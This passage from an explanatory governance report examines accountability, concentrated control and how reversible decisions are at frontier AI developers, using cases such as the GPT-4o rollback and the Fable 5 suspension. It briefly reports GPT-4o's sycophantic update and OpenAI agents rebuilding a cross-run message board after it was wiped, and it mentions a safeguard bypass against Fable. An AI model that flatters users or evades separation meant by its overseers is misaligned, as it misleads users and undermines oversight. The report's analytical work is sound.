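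The assessor should keep the six scores separate, because good disclosure cannot make up for a stop that people are afraid to use. A total of 8 out of 12 would sound respectable, but it would hide the most important fact about the company, that the next head of safety knows what happened to the last one and has reason to fear using the stop.

### How concentration helps

When a large organisation causes harm, outsiders may struggle to find anyone responsible. Dozens of people contributed, some have left, and each can truthfully say the decision was not theirs alone. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member responsible for the group's conduct, or judge each person by what they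 did.

Each has a drawback. A fine on the organisation may not affect the people responsible, while blaming the person at the top may be unfair if subordinates made the decision. Blaming any member is harsher still, and judging everybody individually takes a lot of evidence. Concentrated control makes it much less unfair to blame the person at the top, because the person with the final say had the power to decide otherwise. A legislature that summons a controlling founder can ask why he approved a release, and he can't plausibly reply that his board insisted.

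This advantage is limited because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A founder may approve a release in good faith because someone three levels below him left out an alarming result. Concentrated control makes it clear who approved the release, but the forum still needs records to find out what that person knew.

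Another possible advantage comes from financial self-interest. In 1986 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that a large shareholder has a reason to monitor managers that small shareholders lack. Suppose that proper supervision would cost $2 million in experts and lawyers and raise the company's value by $50 million. A shareholder with 0.1% of the company would gain $50,000 and would not pay for it. A shareholder with 10% would gain $5 million, enough to cover the whole cost. In general, supervision is worth paying for if

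*xG* > *c*,

where *x* is the shareholder's part of the equity, *G* is the gain to the company and *c* is the cost. Here the threshold is 4%.

A controller's incentive to supervise managers depends on the equity stake, while the power to do so depends on votes. Dual-class shares separate the two, so a founder with most of the votes and 3% of the equity would have ample power but a much weaker financial incentive. In *Incentives vs. Control*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2004) built a large sample of American dual-class companies to study the two separately. They found that company value rose with insiders' claim on profits and fell with their votes, and that both effects weakened at higher levels. This fits the idea that a large economic stake disciplines a controller and extra votes do not.

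The argument also assumes that the large shareholder and the manager are different people, which is true at Alphabet but not at Meta. Even a diligent large shareholder looks for waste and missed profits, which may have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

### How concentration hurts

A controller may also use his position to obtain private benefits that other shareholders do not share, such as excessive pay, contracts with his other companies, and the prestige of running a large business. Suppose a deal would cost a company $100 million and bring its controller $20 million personally. If he owns 40% of the equity, his part of the loss is $40 million, so he has no financial reason to approve the deal. If he owns 5%, he loses $5 million through his shares and gains $15 million overall. He gains from any deal in which his private benefit exceeds his part of the company's loss.

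Other shareholders might want to dismiss a controller who behaves this way, but entrenchment prevents them. It also affects the earlier questions on the score sheet. A board that cannot remove the controller may still question him, but he knows he can answer poorly and keep his job.

Concentration can also make overseers dependent on the person they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss a supervisor and who pays them. The energy company Enron paid millions to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. NASA, by contrast, has software that astronauts' lives depend on checked by a separate team with its own managers and budget.

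Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but say it falls short of bank supervision. A bank cannot withhold its supervisor's pay over a disagreement, and the supervisor can move from questions and warnings to binding orders.

Courts might also oversee a controller, but they may not recognise everyone who controls a company as its controller. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, changed its company law in 2025. According to LexBlog, the law now limits the term "controlling stockholder" to shareholders who hold at least a third of the votes or have a contractual right to appoint most of the board. Yet a speaker on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance said that even 30% of the shares gives effective control of a company with a single class of stock. A founder with 30%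 could therefore win most votes without meeting the legal definition, so the assessor should not treat a company's statement that it has no controlling stockholder as proof that nobody controls it.

### Pressures that survive without votes

People who cannot outvote a controller may still influence its decisions. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to an organisation's worsening performance by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and trying to change it, which he called voice. A restaurant's customers can eat elsewhere or complain to the manager.

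Shareholders can usually both voice objections and sell their shares, but dual-class shares weaken their voice and may leave them without a vote. The shares that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, first sold to the public carried no votes (Solomon 2019, *Importance of Inferior Voting Rights*). Snap's new shareholders could still criticise the company in public, but their main remedy was to sell.

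Selling shares puts limited pressure on a company, because the buyer takes the seller's place and the company loses no cash. Heavy selling does lower the share price, which matters if the company pays its staff in shares or needs to raise money. A frontier AI developer that needs billions of dollars for its next data centre is therefore under more pressure from investors who refuse to buy new shares than from those who sell existing ones. That pressure weakens once the developer can pay for its own computing power.

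Employees may have more influence, particularly researchers who would be hard to replace. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads work on testing the company's safety methods, stayed but said publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in line with human intentions. Days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. The timing does not show that either man caused this, but both could speak publicly without a shareholder vote.

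Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, parents move their children from state to private schools. Those who care most about teaching may leave first, so the state school loses the people most likely to demand improvements. If the most worried safety researchers resign from a developer, fewer people inside will object to the next risky release. An assessor should find out whether those who left had tried to change a decision before leaving, and whether anyone with the same concerns now holds their posts.

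Customers can switch to another developer if a comparable model exists and moving their software is not too expensive. But people harmed by a product they never chose cannot respond by switching. Someone who loses his savings to a fraudster using an AI model may not know which company made it. He has to rely on a court, a regulator or an election, so market pressure alone cannot make a controller accountable to him.

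### Evidence from dual-class companies

Studies of dual-class companies give some idea of how controllers behave when other shareholders cannot remove them. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) examined American companies between 1995 and 2003. In their largest sample, insiders (officers and directors) held on average 66.8% of the votes and 39.4% of the claim on profits. The researchers divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the claim on profits at each company, and tested whether a higher ratio went with worse decisions after allowing for factors such as size, debt, industry and year.

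| Outcome | Sample | Difference when the ratio is one standard deviation higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 503 companies | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's annual pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million higher |
| Change in share price around the announcement of an acquisition | 410 acquisitions | 1.04 percentage points lower |
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of capital spending | 427 companies | 27 cents lower |

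A standard deviation measures how widely the companies differ, and here it corresponds to a ratio about 1.4 to 2.1 higher. The pay difference is large compared with the average of $3.5 million. The cash result is the weakest statistically, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time.

Another of their tests is closer to a test of accountability because it measures how controllers responded to criticism. When a company's share price falls sharply after it announces an acquisition, investors are in effect objecting. Masulis and colleagues looked at the quarter of deals that received the worst reactions. Their model predicted that companies would withdraw from 9.3% of these deals where the controllers' ratio of votes to equity was among the lowest, but from only 0.6% where it was among the highest. Only 24 of the 434 deals in the comparison were withdrawn, so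 the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The causation might also run the other way, since incompetent managers might seek extra votes to protect their jobs. The pattern remained when Masulis and colleagues allowed for each company's past profitability, but they acknowledged they could not rule out some other hidden difference.

The effects of extra votes may also change as a company ages. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argued that a founder's vision may be valuable when a company first sells shares but matters less as the company matures, while the founder often sells shares and so has less to lose from bad decisions. They proposed that the extra votes lapse after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the controller vote to extend them.

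Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested this reasoning on American companies that went public between 1980 and 2019. They paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size and profitability that were in the same industry and had listed within two years of them. They compared the companies in each pair using Tobin's Q, a ratio that is high when investors value a company well above the recorded value of its assets.

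At the end of their first financial year on the market, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20 and the others 2.81, a premium of about 14%. The premium then shrank and had become a discount after seven to nine years. This may explain why Jay Ritter found such strong returns at technology companies with several share classes, since he followed them for only three years. In two of three additional checks by Cremers and colleagues, the discount did not appear until the ninth year or later, so the turning point is uncertain.

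The gap between the insiders' votes and their equity widened over the same period, from an average of 14.7 percentage points in the first year to 22.7 eight years after listing. Companies whose gap had grown lost about 0.5 of Q relative to single-class companies, while those whose gap had not grown lost about 0.2, which could have been chance. This supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's explanation, although investors may have been too enthusiastic about some young companies and let their founders demand extra votes.

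Few controllers gave up their extra votes voluntarily. Only 124 of 695 dual-class companies, about 18%, moved to equal votes within nine years. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument that a controller with a small stake receives only a small share of the gain from equal votes. If equal votes would add $10 billion to a company's value, a founder with 5% of the equity would gain $500 million, and he would refuse if control were worth more than that to him. *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) reports that the rules at over 80% of dual-class companies allowed the controller to keep control with less than 10% of the equity, and a sizeable fraction allowed less than 5%.

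### Long-term projects and the public interest

Founders reply that they need protection because public investors are impatient. A research programme may lose money for years before it produces anything, and shareholders who judge it by quarterly results could stop it too early. Cremers and colleagues provide some support for this. In the first six years after listing, dual-class companies with founders aged 49 or under in a leading role had a Q about 0.57 higher than single-class companies without a founder in such a role. Companies with older founders had no clear premium. The paper also cites Jordan, Kim and Liu, who found that dual-class companies had fewer short-term institutional investors.

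The protection that lets an AI developer's founder delay a profitable model for safety reasons also lets him rush out a dangerous one to pursue a long-term ambition of his own. The premium for young founders was also temporary, and their companies later lost far more value than those with older founders. At most, the evidence supports protecting founders for a limited time.

Share prices are a poor measure of accountability to the public. If a developer delays a model for three months to fix a serious flaw and loses $2 billion in sales, its shareholders may be worse off and everyone else safer. If it releases the model at once and criminals use it to rob people who can't trace or sue the company, its share price may rise. A study of shareholder value would count the delay as a failure and the release as a success.

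The finding on acquisitions is more relevant to AI safety than the findings on price, because it concerns whether controllers change course when outsiders object. An assessor can collect equivalent evidence at an AI developer by listing the serious warnings from staff, evaluators and regulators over the past two years and counting how many changed a decision.

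## Testing whether a bad decision can be undone

Even a controller who listens to a warning may be unable to act on it in time. A developer can correct some decisions within hours but cannot undo others, even when everyone regrets them. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which requires people with the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability. A bad decision can be undone in practice only where both exist.

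### Six decisions ranked

The table runs roughly from the easiest decision to undo to the hardest, with approximate times.

| What someone wants to undo | How they would do it | Time needed | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A change to a hosted model | Send users' requests back to the earlier version | Hours to days | Harm from answers people have already acted on |
| The release of a hosted model | Cut off access | Minutes to hours | The same harm, plus disruption for users |
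| A training run | Stop the chips and keep or delete the saved weights | Minutes to stop | The money already spent |
| Public dependence on a model | Move to other suppliers and rebuild software and skills | Months to years | Lost knowledge and jobs |
| An open release or theft of weights | No complete method exists | Never complete | Every copy in other hands |
| The choice of who controls the developer | Outvote the controller or obtain their consent | From one meeting to never | Everything the controller did in the meantime |

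The last row varies most, and it affects the others because whoever controls the developer usually decides whether to attempt the other reversals.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A developer can change a hosted model by training it further, rewriting the instructions that accompany every conversation, or adding filters around it. The earlier version stays in storage, so engineers can switch users back without asking them to install anything.

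In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update, fully released on 25 April, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were mistaken or about to do something rash. A week later, OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

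Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI needed nobody's permission, and it had a commercial reason to act because users were mocking the model in public. The rollback could not help people who had already followed bad advice. Being able to reverse a decision easily may also make a developer less careful beforehand, since OpenAI would have taken the testers' doubts more seriously if it had been unable to go back.

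### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Withdrawing a hosted model is also technically easy, but the developer loses customers, so its controller may refuse. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

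Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter dated 12 June. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported receiving the letter at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and the order also covered its foreign employees, so it cut off access for everyone that evening.

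The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, got around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its paper *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, so whether the original release was a bad decision can still be disputed.

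Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the licence requirement, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), which cites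 Reuters.

#### What the suspension cost

It is unclear how much Anthropic lost in sales. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reported that the company offered partial refunds to customers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June. The larger worry was its planned share sale. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out how hard it is to list a company worth nearly $1 trillion when one of its main products is off the market.

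The forecaster FutureSearch tried to estimate the damage. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from a model and do not measure Anthropic's actual losses. The median forecast for the listing date also moved only a few weeks, from December to November.

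Some consequences outlasted the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and significant computing power for testing and research. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that similar orders could follow and could harm its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

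Anthropic had been able to withdraw Fable all along, but Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted government requests to do so voluntarily. Amodei may have been right about the risk, but the case shows that knowing a controller can withdraw a model is little help in predicting when it would. The case is weaker evidence about older models, because Fable had been on the market for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

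### Halting training and ending dependence

During a training run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. If someone stops the run, engineers can resume from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. They can also go back to an earlier checkpoint if they think later training taught the model something harmful. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a frontier AI developer can halt training when it chooses to.

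The main cost of pausing a training run is idle equipment. Suppose a developer rents chips for $20 million a day and stops a run for two weeks. It would waste $280 million if the chips sat unused, but much less if it used them to serve customers. A longer pause may also let a rival get ahead, which a controller may find harder to accept than the wasted rent.

Stopping a system does not by itself remove the behaviour that caused concern. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents used a message board to communicate across test runs that the company meant to keep separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service behind it, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. An assessor should check whether a problem came back after a developer claimed to have fixed it.

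Public dependence takes longer to undo because the obstacles lie with the users. A hospital that uses a model to sort referrals may connect it to patient records, adjust its procedures to suit the model and stop training clerks to do the work. If the developer withdraws the model two years later, the hospital needs a replacement, new software and staff who can sort referrals by hand. Each new user makes withdrawal harder, so a decision that was easy to reverse in its first week may become very hard to reverse without any further decision.

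The American military's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to switch AI suppliers. After the two clashed over military uses of Claude in early 2026, the military set out to replace Anthropic's models. About three months later, by its own account, it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere (Fortune, 2026). Up to a third of the work may still have remained, even though the military had plenty of money, a strong motive and several alternative suppliers. A small hospital with less money would probably need longer to switch.

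### Weights that nobody can recall

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the weights of WizardLM-2, then removed them within about a day because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the files and soon posted copies elsewhere. Microsoft could delete only its own copy, although it had noticed its mistake sooner than OpenAI did with GPT-4o and was just as willing to act.

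Stolen or leaked weights create the same problem, even though the developer never decided to publish them. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating.

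The Fable case shows how much reversibility depends on where a model is hosted. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was among the models that could reproduce the disputed exploit. Lutnick could put Fable out of reach within hours by sending a letter, but that would not delete the copies of an open model on computers around the world.

Governments and companies can still make published weights harder to use. Large download sites can remove them, cloud providers can refuse to run them, and courts can punish people who misuse them. These measures work better against ordinary users than against determined criminals, who need only one copy. The developer can also release a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch.

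### Changing who controls the developer

Replacing a controller is a legal process, so it can be very easy or almost impossible. Shareholders of an ordinary company can replace its directors at a meeting. One vote may also be enough to issue shares that give one person a majority, but ending that arrangement usually requires the consent of the person who benefits most from it. Cremers and colleagues found that few controllers of dual-class companies consent.

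At Anthropic, the trust can replace most of the directors, but outside shareholders cannot take away the founders' majority of general votes. Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders could have negotiated a different share structure with existing investors. Afterwards, a change would also affect people who had bought shares on the prospectus's terms. The best time to test whether anyone can reverse a grant of control is therefore before the company makes it.

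### What the power to undo is worth

Economists can put a value on keeping a decision open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that people could preserve now and develop later, but could not restore once they had developed it. They showed that preservation has an extra benefit, often called option value, when people expect to learn more about the consequences, even if those people are not averse to risk. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry showed that a planner who considers only average outcomes and ignores the chance to learn will choose irreversible projects too often.

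The same reasoning applies to a developer that can either publish a model's weights or host the model. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the model is safe. Open release is worth 60 if it is safe, because more people can adapt it, and costs 100 if it is harmful. Its expected value is

0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12.

Hosting is worth 50 if the model is safe. If it is harmful, the cost is only 10 when the controller withdraws it, but 100 when the controller leaves it running. Let *q* be the probability that the controller withdraws a harmful model. The expected value of hosting is then

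0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × [10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 5 + 27*q*.

Hosting is worth 32 if the controller always withdraws a harmful model and 5 if the controller never does. Open release is worth 12, which is better than hosting under a controller who never withdraws, because users of the hosted model lose the freedom of open weights and get no protection in return. If the controller withdraws a harmful model with probability *q*, hosting is better only when 5 + 27*q* is greater than 12, so *q* must exceed about 0.26. A planner who forgot that the model could be withdrawn would compare 5 with 12 and publish the weights, which is the mistake Henry described.

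The power to undo a decision is worth little if the person who holds it is unwilling to use it. For a withdrawal to work, someone must notice the harm, the controller must be willing to act, and the withdrawal must come before most of the damage. If those chances are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, *q* is 0.36 and hosting is worth 14.7. If the chance that the controller is willing falls to 0.3, *q* drops to about 0.22 and hosting is worth 10.8, which makes open release the better choice even though the technology has not changed.

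A controller may be reluctant to withdraw a model because doing so would cost money, or because of a sincere belief that the model is safe. Setting a rule in advance for when to stop can help in both cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A developer could similarly commit to suspending a model after a specified kind of incident. The rule would not cover harms that nobody had thought to specify, and the controller would still need to keep it in place when following it became expensive.

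The threshold also depends on how likely the model is to be safe. If that probability is 0.5, *q* only needs to exceed 0.11. If it is 0.9, hosting is no better than open release even with a perfectly willing controller, since both are worth 44. The example therefore supports hosting models whose dangers are uncertain, but gives much less reason to insist on it for models that people already understand well.

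### Vetoes on release and on correction

Requiring several people to agree before a release may prevent a bad one, but it can also make a bad release harder to correct if the same people must agree to the correction. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding veto players either shrinks the set of changes they would all accept or leaves it unchanged. When the set shrinks, existing policies become more stable, whether they are good or bad.

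Vetoes preserve the status quo, which changes when a model is released. Before the release, every veto helps keep the model from people outside the developer, but once they are using it, a veto on withdrawal keeps it available to them.

Suppose three bodies decide independently, and each has a 50% chance of approving a bad release and an 80% chance of approving its later correction.

| Who must agree | Chance that a bad release goes ahead | Chance that a correction then fails | Chance that a bad release happens and stays |
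| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One body, for both decisions | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| All three bodies, for both decisions | 12.5% | 48.8% | 6.1% |
| All three to release, any one to withdraw | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Three vetoes still do better than one overall, but they make corrections fail much more often. The last rule avoids this by requiring more agreement for a dangerous step than for a safe one. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two practices that follow the same logic. Any station can stop a rocket launch with a single "no-go", and any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. A rocket on the ground and a stopped production line are usually safe, but switching off an AI model that a hospital needs tonight can itself cause harm.

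Letting any one body withdraw a model also increases the risk of false alarms. If each of the three has a 10% chance of wrongly withdrawing a safe model, the chance that at least one does so is about 27%. The figures would change if the bodies did not decide independently. Tsebelis pointed out that an extra veto player whose preferences lie between those of existing ones adds no constraint. Two committees with mostly the same members may therefore offer little more protection than one.

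In the Fable case, one official could impose the order and lift it. That made the government quick to act and to correct itself, but Anthropic had no second decision-maker it could ask to reject the order beforehand. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A hearing before every suspension would catch more mistaken orders, but it would also leave a dangerous model running until the hearing ended.

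### The case for weights that nobody can take back

Supporters of open weights see permanence as a protection. A controller who can undo a bad decision can also undo a good one, and users of a hosted model have to accept either. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no notice. Many users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers, but removed it again in February 2026. Anyone with a downloaded copy of an open model can keep using the same version for as long as they like, which also lets researchers repeat old experiments.

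Governments can also take hosted models away. The order against Fable cut off every foreign user, although few of them had any say in American politics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected at the time to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had itself limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. With open weights, users abroad would have been less exposed to US government decisions, but they would still have needed chips or a local company to run the model.

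The earlier calculation left out this benefit because it assumed that the controller never withdraws a safe model. Let *r* be the probability that the controller withdraws a safe model, and suppose users then get no value from it. The expected value of hosting becomes 5 + 27*q* − 35*r*. If the controller withdraws half of all harmful models, hosting has a lower expected value than open release once *r* exceeds about 0.19. Even someone who takes the danger of misuse seriously might therefore prefer a permanent release if the controller is erratic or self-interested.

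The irreversibility of an open release also matters less when the model adds little to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, acknowledged that developers cannot take back access to open weights. It argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the extra danger compared with existing tools such as closed models and web searches, and found that studies of several kinds of misuse had not done this well. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, an open release today may bring some harm forward without creating a permanent new danger.

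But six months could be long enough for a serious attack, and marginal risk can grow after publication. People may retrain an open model, connect it to new tools or find abilities that its developer missed. The developer cannot then undo the release, however careful its original assessment was. A security flaw in the model can also keep affecting users, because nobody can repair every copy.

A staged release keeps some of the advantages of both. In 2019 OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse before each larger release. This let it learn before the last irreversible step. The approach is useful only if whoever controls the developer is willing to stop after bad news.

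### Five questions about reversibility

An assessor can test any decision on the list with five questions, answered below for the update to GPT-4o, the release of Fable 5 and the publication of WizardLM-2's weights.

| Question | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 release | WizardLM-2 weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, apart from advice people had followed | Yes, apart from earlier use | No, because copies had spread |
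| Who can order it? | OpenAI | Anthropic or the American government | Microsoft, for its own copy only |
| How fast? | About a day, once OpenAI began the rollback | A few hours after the order | About a day to remove the official copy |
| At what cost to the controller? | Some embarrassment | Lost access for customers, a risk to the listing and new duties to the government | Some embarrassment |
| Has anyone done it? | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, under a legal order | Microsoft tried, but copies remained |

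The assessor should complete the sheet before the developer acts, and ask for evidence such as the date of the last drill and how long it took. The fourth answer needs particular attention because a controller who would lose $5 billion by withdrawing a model has a reason to doubt warnings about it. If the answer to the first question is no, even a willing controller with a fast procedure cannot undo the decision. In that case, whoever has the authority to stop the developer needs to see the safety evidence before the weights leave the developer's machines.

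## Whether one controller is safer than several

A single developer can make a dangerous model permanently available to everyone by publishing its weights, so the number of independent controllers matters even if all are equally careful. To isolate the effect of number, an assessor should compare one founder with five founders, or one ministry with five ministries. Comparing one reckless founder with five cautious universities would mostly show the difference between founders and universities.

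### How two reviewers combine their mistakes

People who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) argued that the overall rate of each mistake depends on how an organisation or economy arranges its decision-makers. It compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if two reviewers in turn approve it, with a polyarchy, in which two firms decide independently and a project that one rejects can still go ahead at the other.

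If each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, and their judgements are independent, the chance that it goes ahead is

*p*² if both must approve it, and

1 − (1 − *p*)² if either approval is enough.

A polyarchy is more likely than a hierarchy to accept a project, by 2*p*(1 − *p*), the probability that the reviewers disagree. When they disagree, a hierarchy rejects the project and a polyarchy accepts it.

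Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of the model releases that would turn out well and 30% of those that would turn out badly.

| Who must approve | Good releases that go ahead | Bad releases that go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two reviewers | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two reviewers | 96% | 51% |

Two rival developers that could each release a similar model form a polyarchy. A developer whose chief executive and safety committee must both agree to a release is a hierarchy. A founder who decides alone is a single reviewer. In this example, the lone founder lets through fewer bad releases than two independent founders would, but more than three times as many as a company where a second reviewer can actually block a release. Reducing the number of developers to one therefore gives the public only part of the protection that a hierarchy offers.

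Whether to accept projects with mixed reviews depends on what is at stake. Let *a* be the fraction of proposed releases that are good, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a bad one. If a reviewer approves good releases with probability *g* and bad ones with probability *b*, a polyarchy does better when

*aGg*(1 − *g*) > (1 − *a*)*Lb*(1 − *b*).

If nine in ten proposed releases are good, a polyarchy does better in the example as long as the harm from a bad release is less than about 6.9 times the benefit of a good one. Most changes to a chatbot's tone probably meet that condition, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not.

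Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the arrangement. In the discussion paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let each reviewer set its own threshold for approval. Firms in a polyarchy chose stricter thresholds than the two levels of a hierarchy, because nobody would recheck their approvals and some of the projects that reached them had already been rejected elsewhere. In one worked example, these stricter thresholds reversed part of the earlier result, so that the polyarchy did better when fewer than half of the projects were good.

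Independent developers might similarly take more care if they know that nobody else will check their work. But each firm in the model bears the full loss from a bad project it accepts. An AI developer's owners keep much of the profit from a release, while strangers may suffer most of the harm. The owners therefore have less reason to set a strict threshold.

The firms in the model also cannot tell which projects a rival has already rejected. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if firms labelled the projects they rejected, other firms could apply a different standard to those projects. Similarly, an AI developer that shelved a model because of a dangerous ability could tell its rivals about that ability, so that the next developer knew what to test for. This would keep some of the benefit of a second review without merging the companies.

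A single controller also makes results depend more on who holds the post. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A very capable person at the top greatly improves later appointments, and an incapable one presumably makes them much worse. When a decision can't be reversed, the worst holder of the post matters more than the average one.

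### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person with the most optimistic view of it decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this problem with the case of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a few European rabbits for hunting in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

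If *N* people decide independently and each has a probability *p* of wrongly taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of making an irreversible mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%. For five developers to pose the same 10% risk as one, each would have to reduce its own chance to about 2.1%.

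In the model, every decision-maker wants what is best for the public, and none is optimistic on average. But their estimates of a step's value contain random errors, and the largest overestimate determines the outcome. If a step's harm equals the typical size of these errors, a single decision-maker would wrongly take it about 16% of the time. With four decision-makers, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%.

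People who understand the problem can correct for it by setting a higher threshold for acting. Before acting, a developer could ask what it would believe if every other developer had looked at similar evidence and decided against it. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, two decision-makers should each act only if their estimate of the net benefit exceeds about half the typical error in such estimates, and four should each require a full typical error. However, each has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to be equally cautious. A developer that expects a rival to go ahead anyway may see little point in holding back.

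#### When developers make the same mistake

The 41% figure depends on the developers' mistakes being independent, which is unlikely if they hire from the same universities, train on similar data and rely on the same safety tests. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledged that real decision-makers probably share some of their information.

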